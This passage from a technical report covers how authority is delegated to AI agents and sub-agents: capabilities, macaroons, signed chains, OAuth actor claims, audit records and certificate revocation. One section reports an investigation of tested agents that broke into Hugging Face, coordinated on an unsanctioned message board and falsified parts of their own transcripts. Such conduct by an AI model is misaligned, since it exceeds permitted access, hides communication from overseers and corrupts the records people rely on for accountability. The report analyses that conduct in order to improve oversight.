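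The critics' description fits many AI agents quite well, because a bearer token is a string that a sub-agent can copy and send to anyone. A firm can still use a forwarder as long as it keeps the real token away from its agents. For example, its payment gateway could hold the bank's token, and the sub-agents could have access only to the gateway.

The security researcher Peter Gutmann (2015) objected to the paper on a mailing list, saying that one can "demolish" all sorts of myths by choosing examples carefully and proposing solutions that don't have to work in practice. This is unfair to the forwarder, which designers built into the CAP-III system. The operating systems KeyKOS and EROS also made long chains of forwarders faster. But the objection has some force for agents that deal with outside companies. The bank in the purchasing-agent example pays whenever the signature is valid, so an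 agent that holds the signing key can bypass any forwarder.

### How Horton assigns responsibility

The complaint that capability systems make it hard to assign blame lasted longer. A capability works for whoever presents it, so a service that receives one has no obvious person to record as responsible. In 2007, Miller, Donnelley and Karp acknowledged that nobody had yet refuted the complaint, and they proposed a protocol called Horton, which attaches a responsible party to each hand-over.

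Suppose Alice runs a purchasing agent, Bob runs a checking service and Carol runs a supplier register. Alice already uses both services. She wants Bob to check a supplier against Carol's register, which Bob can't yet reach.

Horton puts two small programs on every connection. The *proxy*, on the side that makes requests, has a label for the party responsible for the service. The *stub*, on the side that receives them, has a label for the party responsible for the requests. Alice therefore has one proxy labelled "Bob" and another labelled "Carol", while Bob and Carol each have a stub labelled "Alice". Anyone can also seal a digital box so that only a chosen party can open it. The introduction then goes as follows:

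1. Alice's agent asks Bob's service to check a supplier and attaches its access to Carol's register. Alice's "Bob" proxy intercepts the message.
2. The proxy asks Carol's "Alice" stub to create a new stub for Bob.
3. Carol's side can record the request. It then creates a stub for the register, labelled "Bob".
4. Carol's side wraps the access to this stub so that only Bob can open it, and returns the package to Alice.
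5. Alice's proxy sends Bob the original request, the package and Carol's identity. Bob's side can record that Alice made the request.
6. Bob's side opens the package with Carol's help and creates a proxy labelled "Carol".
7. Bob's service receives the request and consults the register through its new proxy. Carol can now record these queries under Bob's name.

Alice doesn't have to make the introduction properly, but she has a good reason to. If she let Bob use her own connection to the register instead, Carol would blame her for everything Bob did. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's draft *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, to which Karp contributed, describes a similar default as sensible in some systems: people are responsible for what their delegates do unless they can meaningfully assign that responsibility to someone else.

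The wrapping prevents Alice from framing the others. If Carol returned the new access unwrapped, Alice could use it herself and Carol would blame Bob. If Carol only sealed the access in a box for Bob, Alice could swap the box for one containing access to a fake register, and Bob would blame Carol for the fake register's answers.

Carol's box therefore contains only a way to ask for the access. Bob opens it and replies with a second box that only Carol can open. It contains a place to put the access. Carol opens this second box and delivers the access. Alice can't imitate this last step because she can't open a box sealed for Carol.

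If Bob misuses the register, Carol can now shut off his stub without affecting Alice. But she should blame Bob rather than Alice only if she knows the two are independent. Otherwise Alice might be acting under the name "Bob", which is a serious possibility when anyone can start a new agent in seconds.

The records also have limited value as evidence. Miller, Donnelley and Karp deliberately avoided giving the parties proof they could use against one another before outsiders, and they accept that someone can put false entries in their own log. Carol's log is good enough for deciding whom to cut off, but in court it would count only as her claim against Bob's.

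Horton also reduces Alice's control, because Bob's new connection goes directly to Carol and only Carol can close it. Alice could keep control by routing Bob's queries through her own forwarder, but Carol would then receive them through Alice's connection and hold Alice responsible for them.

### Macaroons

Carol has to take part in every introduction under Horton. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a bearer token whose holder can narrow its authority without contacting anyone. The token, called a macaroon, carries a list of restrictions called *caveats*. It relies on HMAC, a function that computes a short code from a message and a secret key. Without the key, nobody can compute the code for a new message or work out the key from the code.

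Suppose the bank issues a macaroon for spending up to €10,000 from the firm's account. The purchasing agent wants a sub-agent to spend at most €2,000, and only at a supplier called Northgate Paper. The bank has a root key *K* that nobody else knows, and the signatures form a chain:

s₀ = HMAC(*K*, serial number)

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "total ≤ €10,000")

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "total ≤ €2,000")

s₃ = HMAC(s₂, "supplier = Northgate Paper")

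Each signature is the key for the next line. The bank computes s₀ and s₁ and gives the purchasing agent the serial number, the first caveat and s₁. The agent can then compute s₂ and s₃ by itself. It gives the sub-agent the serial number, all three caveats and s₃, but not the earlier signatures.

When the sub-agent requests a payment, the bank recomputes the chain from *K*. It pays if the result matches s₃ and the payment satisfies every caveat. A first payment of €1,500 to Northgate would go through, but €2,500 to Northgate or €50 to anyone else would not. To remove the restriction to one supplier, the sub-agent would need s₂, which it can't work out from s₃. It could add a caveat of "total ≤ €9,000", but the €2,000 limit would still apply.

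The bank still has to track what the sub-agent has spent, or the sub-agent could make the €1,500 payment every day. Zhu and Wang keep an agent's balance in an outside ledger for a similar reason.

The cryptography is sound and fast. Birgisson and colleagues report that López-Alt's formal study, *Cryptographic Security of Macaroon Authorization Credentials* (2013), produced complete security proofs for three versions. In their measurements, an HMAC took about three microseconds, while a signature with the widely used RSA method took over 150 times as long.

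But the chain proves only that the restrictions are intact, not who added them. The bank sees three caveats and a valid signature. It can't tell whether the purchasing agent added the supplier restriction or the sub-agent added it before passing the macaroon to another agent, because the calculation is the same in either case. Writing a name into a caveat doesn't help, because any holder can write any name.

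A caveat can require fresh proof from an outside service, such as confirmation that the firm's accountant has approved the payment. This proof shows that the accountant was involved, but not who delegated the task. Such a caveat may even hide who is using the macaroon. In Birgisson and colleagues' main example, a forum lets Bob read a file at a storage service if a login service confirms that he is Bob. The storage service can check the confirmation without learning Bob's name. This protects his privacy, but an investigator would have to ask the login service who he was.

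An outside auditor also can't check a macaroon independently. Checking it requires the root key, and anyone with that key can create whatever macaroons they like. If the firm and the bank disagreed about what the firm had authorised, the firm would have to trust the bank's own check.

### Chains of signed certificates

The firm could instead sign a certificate authorising spending of up to €10,000 under the purchasing agent's public key. The agent would then sign another, authorising up to €2,000 of spending with Northgate Paper under the sub-agent's key, and the sub-agent would sign each payment order. Anyone who trusts the firm's public key could check all the signatures and see whose key was used to approve each step.

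Each of Zhou's certificates names the party that issued it, and the number of further hand-overs it allows must fall at every step. Agents can issue certificates to sub-agents but not to people or companies, so a person or organisation always remains at the top. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* similarly proposes a signed delegation that ties an agent's actions to a human principal for a limited time.

Identifying the parties in such a chain requires linking their keys to known parties, which signatures alone don't do. Birgisson and colleagues also outline a public-key version of macaroons, in which each delegator creates a new key pair for the recipient. Outsiders could check the signatures but would not necessarily learn whose keys they were.

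A chain must also be tied to the action it authorises. The Decentralized Identity Foundation describes a deployed system that signed the permissions and the request separately. An attacker exploited this by attaching a different request to valid permissions. The solution was a single signature covering both.

A certificate also does not help if an agent delegates without issuing one. The sub-agent might ask the purchasing agent to sign payment orders on its behalf. The bank would then see the purchasing agent's valid signature and could not tell from it that a sub-agent was involved.

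### Limiting harm and finding who answers

Attenuation limits what can go wrong, while attribution says who answers for it. A system can have either without the other. Suppose someone takes over a sub-agent and tries to spend as much of the firm's €10,000 as possible:

| What the sub-agent received | Most it can spend | What the bank's records show |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the purchasing agent's API key | €10,000 | Someone used the shared key |
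| Its own account with full rights | €10,000 | The sub-agent's account made the payments |
| A macaroon with a €2,000 limit | €2,000 | The restrictions, but not who added them |
| A signed chain with a €2,000 limit | €2,000 | The firm, the purchasing agent and the sub-agent |

A separate account makes it easy to find the sub-agent responsible for a loss, but by then the firm may have lost everything. The macaroon keeps the loss small even if nobody finds out which sub-agent caused it. But if a hundred sub-agents each lose a little, the firm may be unable to tell which ones to stop.

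Miller, Donnelley and Karp recommend first limiting users to damage that can be repaired, then using attribution to cut off those who cause it. Their example is a wiki that lets strangers edit pages but not the history, so others can restore a damaged page and block whoever damaged it. Payments are harder to reverse than edits, so a firm needs tighter limits on an agent that spends money than on one that only drafts documents.

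### One unverifiable agent in a chain

Even a signed chain that includes every name doesn't show how an agent produced its result. A sub-agent with a valid certificate could secretly run a model other than the one it declared and sign the output. To detect this, Zhou uses *replay*, which means rerunning the declared model on the recorded input.

In March 2026, Zhou proved the Chain Verifiability Theorem, which applies to a chain that starts with a person or organisation, v₀, and continues through agents v₁ to vₙ, each working on the output of the one before. If agent v_k can't be replayed, nobody can use replay to trace any later agent's output back to v₀, even if every later agent can be replayed perfectly.

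Suppose a sub-agent checks suppliers, a second agent prepares orders from its results, and a third pays. If the checks can't be replayed, the first agent may have run the wrong model and approved a fake supplier. Replaying the other two would show that the second correctly prepared an order for an approved supplier and the third correctly paid it, but not whether the approval was genuine. The proof repeats this step along the chain.

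Zhou's result assumes that attackers have not compromised the person or organisation at the top and can't forge signatures. Replay also needs an authentic record of the input and access to the same version of the model, which may require the provider's cooperation. Zhou relies on the sender of each input to sign it, so that the agent under investigation can't substitute a different one. If one of these records is missing, the chain breaks there too.

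Replay works much better for some models than for others. Zhou ran nine models repeatedly on the same prompts, with settings meant to keep their answers consistent, and measured how closely the answers matched character by character. The average match ranged from 0.987 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.169 for Kimi K2.5. Zhou lowers the pass mark to 0.10 for prose, but answers from different models matched at 0.114 on average across all tasks, so a substituted model could pass on this measure alone. Zhou therefore combines four measures of similarity, which should help, but it would be unwise to treat one successful replay of a written answer as proof.

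Zhou recommends putting the most repeatable models in the middle of a chain. Where an agent can't be replayed, Zhou suggests adding a human check, running the agent on trusted hardware that can attest to what it ran, or having the work done twice. A firm may also be able to check a result without a replay. For example, the paying agent could look up the supplier's account number in an independent register. This would often be more useful than a replay, because a model that accepted a forged invoice might well accept it again.

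### When one of two principals withdraws

A sub-agent may hold authority from more than one principal. Suppose two firms, Ash and Birch, share a sub-agent that buys paper. Each authorises it to spend €2,000, and then Ash withdraws.

If the sub-agent holds two separate capabilities, Ash can cancel the one it granted and leave Birch's €2,000 available. If someone has combined them into one €4,000 credential, Ash can't cancel its share without cancelling Birch's too.

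A sub-agent with separate capabilities can still use the wrong one. Suppose it is partway through an order for Ash when Ash withdraws. If it completes the order with Birch's money, it becomes a confused deputy, because Ash has no right to that money. Under an access list, the bank might approve the payment because the sub-agent is still on the list. With capabilities, the sub-agent has to present either Ash's, which no longer works, or Birch's, which shows whose authority it used. Birch could prevent the misuse by limiting its capability to payments for goods delivered to Birch's address.

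Some actions need authority from both principals. If the sub-agent was about to place a single order for €4,000, it has lost half its authority for that order, and the bank should refuse the order. Zhang and Zhang's rule that each action must fall under a single grant would have blocked the order even before Ash withdrew. The firms could sign a joint grant instead, but they would have to agree in advance whether either could end it alone. The Decentralized Identity Foundation says a delegate may legitimately combine permissions from different sources, but the combination can exceed what any grantor intended. The Foundation sees a need to evaluate the combined authority when the delegate acts.

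Ash's notice withdrawing the sub-agent's access and the sub-agent's request for a payment from Ash's account may also be on their way to the bank at the same time. The Foundation calls this race unavoidable and asks services to act on withdrawals promptly. A fair rule would hold Ash responsible for payments the bank accepted before it received the notice, since Ash chose to give the sub-agent access and the bank could not have known it had been withdrawn. The law of apparent authority often leads to a similar result.

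### What agent systems use now

In September 2026, Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources on how agents receive authority to use tools. Among deployed products, they found that the large cloud providers' permission systems came closest to checking each action. Amazon's Bedrock Agents restrict an agent to certain groups of actions, Google's Vertex AI Agent Builder ties limited OAuth tokens to particular tools, and Microsoft's Azure gives programs their own identities and roles. These systems can partly narrow the authority passed to an agent and can identify the agent. But the service at the end of the chain doesn't receive information about what the human principal delegated or which task the action was for.

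Some designs pass narrowed references between sub-agents instead of sharing credentials. But Surapani and colleagues found that none of the frameworks they reviewed enforced object capabilities all the way from the human principal to the tool, and they describe macaroon-style tokens for agents as early proposals. One of these, the Agent Identity Protocol, combines an agent's identity, its narrowed authority and evidence of each hand-over in a single chain of tokens. Its adoption depends on tool providers agreeing on how to write and check the restrictions.

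Macaroons have existed since 2014, so speed is probably not what has limited their use. In slides from 2024, Madden listed the lack of a standard as a reason not to use them, and added that few people like the software library that serves as an unofficial standard. Madden also showed that macaroons can carry the usual OAuth restrictions, such as an expiry time, so firms could add them to existing systems.

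The Decentralized Identity Foundation warns that avoiding these difficulties by forbidding delegation leads to shared credentials and excess privilege, because an agent that can't create a narrower grant for its sub-agents may give them its own credentials.

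## Records that show who delegated what to whom

When an agent uses another party's credentials, an ordinary log attributes its actions to that party. Identifying who acted, and on whose authority, requires additional records.

An *audit record* is a statement of an action, a delegation or a change of authority, kept for later examination. A log is mostly for the engineers who run a program, and its entries describe events inside one system. A bank's log might contain the line "€4,000 paid, 18 March, 10:42", which is enough for an engineer checking whether payments are going through. An audit record of the same payment would add which agent ordered it, for whom, under which grant of authority and after what earlier event. People outside the bank should also be able to check the record.

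### Impersonation and delegation

OAuth 2.0, the standard behind many access tokens, has had a way to put an agent's name next to its user's since January 2020. That month, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, published *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues. It distinguishes impersonation from delegation.

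Under *impersonation*, the agent receives a token that identifies only the user. The service can't tell the agent from the user, so it records the agent's actions as the user's. The token may still limit what the agent can do, for example by allowing only one purchase. Under *delegation*, the token names both the user and the agent, so the service can record that the agent acted on the user's behalf.

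Impersonation is common in practice, often without a special token. The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026) describes private equity firms whose AI assistants research possible mergers by logging in to email and document systems as one of the partners. At some insurance companies, agents decide claims while logged in as human adjusters. These reports come from members of the group that wrote the response, so they don't show how widespread the practice is. An adjuster may have to answer for a decision they never saw. The shared login also lets an adjuster who made a bad decision blame the agent.

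The group recommends giving each agent its own credentials, linked to both the agent's software and the person or organisation it acts for, and including this link in every log entry.

### How a token names several actors

RFC 8693 lets a program trade one token for another. When the purchasing agent hands a supplier check to a sub-agent, the exchange could go as follows:

1. The purchasing agent sends the sub-agent the task and its own token.
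2. The sub-agent sends this token to the authorisation server, the system that issues tokens. It adds a second token that proves its own identity, and asks for access to the supplier register.
3. The server checks both tokens and decides whether the sub-agent may act for the firm.
4. If so, the server issues a new token, which can carry narrower permissions than the old one.

A token of this kind consists of short statements called *claims*. The purchasing agent's token might contain these:

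```
{
  "iss": "https://tokens.operator.example",
  "aud": "https://register.example",
  "sub": "the-firm",
  "scope": "suppliers.read suppliers.add",
  "act": { "sub": "purchasing-agent" }
}
```

The sub-agent's new token would then contain:

```
{
  "iss": "https://tokens.operator.example",
  "aud": "https://register.example",
  "sub": "the-firm",
  "scope": "suppliers.read",
  "act": {
    "sub": "checking-agent-1",
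    "act": { "sub": "purchasing-agent" }
  }
}
```

The claim `iss` names the issuer and `aud` the service that should accept the token. The subject claim, `sub`, names the party on whose behalf the agent acts, and `scope` lists what the token permits. The actor claim, `act`, names whoever is acting now, with any earlier actor nested inside it. If the checking agent passed the work on again, the next agent's name would go on the outside and the other two would move one level in. (A real token would normally also have an expiry time.)

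Jones and colleagues require a service to decide on access using only the outer claims and the current actor. They call the earlier actors, whose names are nested in the token, "informational only", so the register would consider the firm, the permission and the checking agent, and disregard the purchasing agent. Even if the register's owner knew that someone had tampered with the purchasing agent, the register could not refuse the checking agent for that reason and still follow the standard. Instead, the authorisation server would have to stop issuing the tokens.

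An investigator can still use the earlier names, but they are only as reliable as the server that wrote them. The purchasing agent doesn't sign its own step, as each delegator does in the signed certificate chains described in the previous section, so a careless or dishonest server could leave the agent out. Because nobody relies on the nested names when granting access, a mistake in them could go unnoticed until a dispute arose.

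The token also leaves out most of what was delegated, although an investigator could still use it to see who passed work to whom. Claims inside `act` may only identify the actor, so the sub-agent's token doesn't show what the purchasing agent asked the sub-agent to check, or that the purchasing agent was also allowed to add suppliers.

The standard lets servers nest actors, but Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues note in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (2026) that it has no common rules for preserving, disclosing or validating the chain over successive exchanges. Two companies could both follow the standard and still be unable to use each other's chains. McGuinness adds in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (2026) that there is no consistent way to mark what kind of actor each name refers to, so "checking-agent-1" could be an AI agent, an ordinary program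 or a person.

The difficulties are greater when the register belongs to another company. According to another draft, *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (2026), the rule that each step may only narrow the authority is often just the issuing company's own policy. The receiving company can't verify from the token that anyone applied the rule.

### Separate records from the user, the agent and the service

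Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) propose a broader solution in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*. In the example that opens their September version, a user asks an agent to book a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. The user wants a refund but doesn't know which of the three agents went wrong, and each company's log may show only that its own step succeeded.

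One proposal is for the user's side, the agent and the outside service each to keep its own record. The user's side records what the user asked for and approved. The agent records its actions and the authority it passed on. The service records requests as it received them, not as the agent described them. If the purchasing agent recorded an order to pay €400 and the bank recorded an order for €4,000, an auditor would know to investigate what happened between the agent and the bank.

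Apart from the service's own records, there are four types, which for the purchasing agent might look like this:

| Type of record | What it captures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Prompts, replies, approvals and refusals | On 1 March, the firm asks the agent to buy office supplies |
| Authorisation transition | A change in what an agent may do, who made it and why | On 1 March, the firm raises the agent's limit from zero to €10,000 |
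| Delegation | Authority that one party passes to another, with its limits | On 12 March, the agent lets a sub-agent read the supplier register until 6 p.m. |
| Action | Something the agent does to another system | On 18 March, the agent orders the bank to pay €4,000 |

A small set of data called the *audit context* links these records. It is sent with each request, in a web header or inside a token, and contains an identifier for the whole piece of work, a reference to the previous event, and the names of the current actor and whoever it acts for. An auditor can collect the records afterwards and join them by their identifiers, so no central system has to monitor everything as it happens.

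After the supplier complained on 20 April, an auditor could start from the bank's record of the payment and follow each record's reference to the previous event. These references might lead to the agent's order, then the sub-agent's approval of the supplier, then the delegation of 12 March, and finally the firm's request. If the sub-agent had approved a false supplier, the auditor would find that approval among these records.

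The authorisation transitions are useful because permissions change. Suppose the firm had cut the agent's limit to €2,000 on 15 March and restored it to €10,000 on 19 March. Anyone who checked the agent's permissions in April would see the restored limit and conclude that the payment was within it. The ordered transitions would show that the payment exceeded the limit in force on 18 March.

These records are for examining events afterwards. Kühlewind and Birkholz do not cover using them to stop an agent while it is working, so their design would help the supplier find out what happened to the €4,000 but would not have stopped the money from leaving the account.

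### Why an agent's own records prove little to others

According to Kühlewind and Birkholz, an agent that records itself can produce useful information about how it is running, but it can't by itself give a third party *non-repudiation*, meaning evidence that the responsible party can't later deny. The operator controls both the agent and its records, so it could leave out an embarrassing action or rewrite the entry after a complaint. Signatures don't prevent this because the operator also has the signing key and can sign the new version, so the supplier would have to trust the company it was accusing.

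Horton, the protocol for assigning responsibility between programs, has the same weakness because each party keeps its own log. Kühlewind and Birkholz respond by treating the agent as untrusted and asking for an auditing service separate from it. They also describe two optional safeguards.

A *transparency log* is a list that its keeper can add entries to, but nobody can alter or remove an entry unnoticed. When the log accepts a signed record, it returns a receipt that fixes the record's content and its place in the list. If the operator had registered its record of the payment on 18 March, it could not have replaced that record without detection after 20 April. But the log doesn't establish that a record is true, so an operator that meant to deceive from the start could register a false one and still get a valid receipt.

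*Attestation* is evidence about the conditions in which a record was made, such as which software was running and how it was configured. It can be as weak as the operator's own signed claim or as strong as a hardware measurement that an independent party has checked. Strong attestation could help settle which model was running on 18 March, after the replacement of the 10th. However, many agents connect over the internet to a model running on the developer's machines. Evidence about the operator's machine wouldn't show which model that was, so the developer would have to supply attestation too.

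A system can use either safeguard, both or neither, so two operators could follow the design and offer evidence of very different quality. A firm would need to ask which safeguards each operator had in place before relying on its evidence.

In a cheaper arrangement, each agent keeps its own records and sends copies to the agent it is dealing with. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that this requires more trust in the operators. It would still be better than a single private log, because an operator that rewrote its own copy would have to explain why the other company's copy was different.

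The bank's record is probably the best evidence in the purchasing-agent example, because the bank saw the actual request and has less reason than the operator to protect the agent's reputation. The bank is not entirely neutral, though, since it may worry that it should have blocked the payment. The design doesn't handle a service that refuses to record what happened, or operators who all collude.

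### The state of the IETF work

The draft is a proposal by two individuals, and the IETF has not adopted it. Its record formats are placeholders. In May 2026, Kühlewind requested a session that could lead to a working group, the kind of committee in which the IETF develops its standards (*Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, 2026). Kühlewind described the task as mostly joining existing standards, with a common record format as the main new part. The IETF declined the request on 6 July.

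The IETF held a session at its next meeting, which ran from 14 to 20 November in San Francisco. The session was exploratory, and its agenda excluded presentations of particular solutions. Speakers were scheduled to cover consumers, companies that use agents to set up cloud services, and records of spoken and written conversations. Half an hour was set aside for open discussion of what a working group should and should not do. Agenda topics included the difference between logging and auditing, privacy, and the overlap with five other efforts.

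Sweeney (2026), an engineer who replied to the proposal on an IETF mailing list, wanted guidance on delegation chains in which some steps use cookies, API keys or homemade session tokens instead of OAuth. This is a practical objection because shared API keys are so common among agents. If the purchasing agent gave its sub-agent an API key, the authorisation server would have no record of the delegation and no token would name the sub-agent.

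It is also unsettled whether a name in a record should refer to a piece of software or to one running instance of it. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that another session at the same meeting discussed how loosely OAuth has treated this distinction. If records name only the software, a thousand copies of an agent will appear under one name.

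### Which agents took part in the Hugging Face break-in

An investigation in the summer of 2026 had to tell copies apart on this scale. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then let three outside researchers examine its records. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published through the AI evaluation organisation METR, draws mainly on a copy of more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had posted on a shared message board OpenAI had not sanctioned, and on about 1,300 transcripts, each containing the actions and reasoning of a single agent.

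OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. The investigators concluded from the records that roughly 1,200 of them had used the board and that about 700 of those had joined the attack. They could also trace some of how the agents had divided the work. One agent had handed out hundreds of assignments, and the recipients had often passed parts of them on. The investigators picked 30 agents' transcripts at random and found that nine of those agents had received work that originated with this one agent.

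Much remained uncertain. The records lacked a small fraction of the relevant communication and activity, and agents had also used other boards. Agents had successfully falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, although all the falsification they saw was small in scale. Some of the times in the report were reconstructed.

The names the agents had chosen for themselves also confused the investigators. Two of the most important agents had names that began with "PHASEONE", which the investigators took for a stage of a project until they learned, on their third visit to OpenAI, that it referred to an agent.

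There was so much material that Wijk and colleagues had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The figures of 1,200 and 700 are therefore good estimates, but nobody has individually confirmed the part each agent played in the events. The investigators also could not find out why a large share of the agents stopped early on 12 July.

This case was easy in one respect because all the agents belonged to one company. It was clear which operator had to answer, and that company had the transcripts and chose to share them. Even so, the investigators found the first data they received incomplete, and OpenAI later provided a broader set. If the agents had belonged to fifty companies, no single company could have supplied all the transcripts, and some would probably have refused.

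Records of the kind Kühlewind and Birkholz propose would have helped with the names and times, and an independent recorder would have made falsified transcripts easier to detect. The records would have helped less with the division of labour, because a delegation record captures authority that one agent gives another, and these agents mostly gave each other tasks. They did this on a board that nobody had set up for delegation, where they had no reason to attach an audit context to their messages. To notice delegation like this, an operator has to record what agents say to each other by any route, which means collecting far more data.

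### What linked records reveal about people

Records that let an investigator trace a payment to its source can also let other people track the principal. Flanagan accepts that identifying agents can help decide who is liable when something goes wrong, but objects that the records may reveal someone's goals and constraints, and which decisions they were willing to leave to a machine. An instruction to find a cheap flight that suits a medical condition and gets the traveller to a job interview without their employer finding out reveals far more than a list of visited airline websites.

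No company involved in that booking needs all of this information. Flanagan is especially worried about identifiers that would let different services connect a person's activities, as advertisers already do across websites. Some services would have a commercial reason to make those connections, because an agent that buys exactly what its user wants never sees an advertisement. Flanagan also notes that a service can often check that an agent has permission without knowing who granted it.

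Kühlewind and Birkholz agree that the risk is real. Even without a request's content, the audit context can show how large a piece of work is, who took part and how they divided it. They and others propose several ways to limit the exposure.

With selective disclosure, each service could receive only the information it needs. The user can keep the content of a conversation while the transparency log receives only a hash of it. An agent can also use a different identifier with each service, so that an airline and a pharmacy can't match their records. Prasad and colleagues propose token formats that show the recipient the whole delegation chain, part of it or only the current actor. Jones and colleagues already advise issuers to include as little data as necessary, and sometimes to identify the user only by a pseudonym.

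This deals with much of Flanagan's objection with little downside, provided someone keeps a record of which identifiers are linked. Otherwise an investigator can't connect the records either. Even with hashes, the log still shows that something happened at a certain time. An outsider might also guess a short, predictable message by hashing likely versions and comparing the results, unless the sender adds random data to the message before hashing it.

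**Sealed identities.** The record can include names that only an auditor with the right key can read. Or a company can replace each name with a meaningless code when a request leaves its systems, and keep the list matching codes to names. The bank would then see codes instead of the names of the firm's staff and agents. But the company with the list may be the one under investigation, and it could lose the list or refuse to hand it over. Encrypting the names to an independent auditor avoids this, but the parties have to agree on an auditor in advance.

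Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Binding Agent ID*, go further. In their system, an approved institution checks a person's identity, and the person can then prove that they passed the check without revealing who they are. A merchant would know that an agent belonged to a verified person. However, a public blockchain links each agent to its owner's entry. The entry doesn't have to contain a name, but if one person's agents all point to the same entry, anyone can see that they have the same owner. Flanagan fears this kind of connection, and revealing the owner's name once would identify the owner of every linked agent.

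**Limited retention** means deleting records after a set period so that they can't leak later. The difficulty is that someone may need the records after they are gone. In the purchasing-agent example, the supplier proved the fraud 33 days after the payment, so if everyone had deleted their records after 30 days, there would have been nothing left to examine. Kühlewind and Birkholz leave the rules on deletion to later guidance, and the question of how long to keep records arises mainly when an agent retires.

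The user's original request is the hardest data to protect because it is usually both the most private and the most useful part of the record. In the flight example, nobody can tell which agent went wrong without knowing that the user asked for a cheap fare. The best arrangement may be for the user to keep the request and register only its hash. A user who wants a refund has good reason to produce the original, and the hash shows that they haven't changed it since. This works less well when the user is the suspect. A person who told an agent to commit fraud would delete the request, and the hash would show only that a request had existed.

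## Withdrawing authority, and whether anyone checks

In the purchasing-agent example, the operator discovered on 25 March that someone had copied the agent's signing key. Good records could help the operator work out what the thief had already done, but only the bank could prevent the next payment, and it pays whenever the signature is valid.

*Revocation* is the withdrawal of a credential or grant before it expires. It works only if the relying party learns of it and acts on it. Even if the operator had declared the key revoked on 25 March, and the organisation that issued the agent's certificate had published this within the hour, the thief could have kept spending if the bank never checked.

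### Four ways for authority to end

Expiry is simpler than revocation because the credential includes an end date, and the bank only has to check it against the current time. Suspension is a temporary hold, which suits an operator that suspects a theft but hasn't confirmed it. Deletion destroys one copy of a credential. The operator may have deleted the agent's copy of the key when it shut the agent down on 31 March, but the thief still had another.

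A valid signature and a future expiry date don't show that a credential is still good. *Provable Authority* (2026), a proposed protocol for people, companies and agents, also requires either a live check of the credential's status or a recent enough signed statement of it.

A firm usually withdraws an employee's access once, when they leave, but it might have to withdraw an agent's several times in a month. Surapani and colleagues list eight reasons to revoke an agent's access: the end of a task, a cancelled workflow, a removed tool, a changed prompt or model, poisoned memory, a leaked credential, abnormal patterns of calls and a detected prompt injection.

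Most of the evidence on whether revocation works comes from web browsers.

### How browsers learn of a revocation

If a thief copies a website's key, the owner asks the certificate authority that issued the site's certificate to revoke it. The authority then has to notify every browser that might encounter the certificate. Engineers have tried several ways of doing this.

With *certificate revocation lists*, the authority publishes a signed list of the serial numbers of all the certificates it has revoked. The browser downloads the list and looks for the number of the certificate it is checking. This wastes a lot of data, because the browser needs only one line of a list that may have thousands.

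The *Online Certificate Status Protocol* (OCSP) lets the browser ask about a single certificate. The authority returns a signed answer of "good", "revoked" or "unknown". The answer is small, but the browser has to wait for it, and the authority learns which site the visitor is opening.

*Stapling* avoids both problems. The website fetches the signed answer in advance and sends it with its certificate, so the browser doesn't have to contact the authority. But a thief who impersonates the site can leave the answer out. Some certificates are therefore marked *Must-Staple*, which means the browser should refuse them if no answer is attached. Even then, the thief could attach a "good" answer issued before the revocation until that answer expired.

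A browser maker can also collect revocations and push them to all its users in regular updates. The browser then checks its own copy without sending a query that could reveal which site the visitor is opening or that an attacker could block. The difficulty is fitting millions of revocations into a small file.

Short-lived certificates make most of this unnecessary. A thief can use a six-day certificate for at most six days, unless the authority issues the thief a new one.

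### Why browsers chose soft-fail

When a browser checks a certificate's status and gets no response, it can either refuse the certificate (*hard-fail*) or accept it (*soft-fail*).

*An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI* (Liu, Tome and colleagues, 2015) explains why browser makers mostly chose soft-fail. Users blame the browser when a page doesn't load, particularly if a rival browser opens the same page. Under hard-fail, a browser's reputation would therefore depend on status servers run by many other organisations. Browser makers also argued that these servers would become tempting targets, since an attacker could make thousands of websites unreachable by overloading one of them. Liu and colleagues replied that browsers can store the servers' answers, and that certificate authorities can spread the load as busy websites do.

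Soft-fail is easy to defeat. Suppose a thief has a shop's stolen key and is on the same café Wi-Fi as one of the shop's customers:

1. The thief intercepts the customer's connection and presents the shop's revoked certificate.
2. The customer's browser asks the authority whether the certificate is still good.
3. The thief blocks the question.
4. The browser gets no answer, accepts the certificate and lets the customer type in a card number.

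Anyone who can impersonate the shop on that network can probably also block the revocation check. A soft-fail check still helps catch careless mistakes, such as a site operator forgetting to replace a revoked certificate, but it provides little protection against a capable thief.

### What researchers measured between 2013 and 2023

Liu and colleagues analyzed 74 scans of the entire IPv4 internet, made between October 2013 and March 2015, which contained about 5.1 million valid website certificates. Authorities had revoked over 8% of the unexpired certificates, mostly because of Heartbleed, a software flaw that could expose websites' secret keys. Before Heartbleed, the figure was just over 1%. Some sites kept using revoked certificates, which made up less than 1% of the certificates in use.

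To test whether browsers check for revoked certificates, the researchers set up their own certificate authority and ran 244 tests on 30 combinations of browser and operating system. The tests varied the length of the certificate chain, the method of checking and how a status server failed. With default settings, no browser both checked every certificate and refused those whose status it couldn't obtain. Internet Explorer did best, while none of the mobile browsers checked at all. Chrome also used a list of revoked certificates that Google pushed to it, but the list contained only 0.35% of the revocations.

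Checking could require large, frequent downloads at the time. A typical certificate's revocation list was 51 kilobytes and the largest list was 76 megabytes. Browsers would have had to keep downloading the lists because 95% of them expired within a day. Liu and colleagues also write that site owners saw little point in revoking certificates because browsers rarely checked them, and that browser makers saw little point in checking because owners rarely requested revocations.

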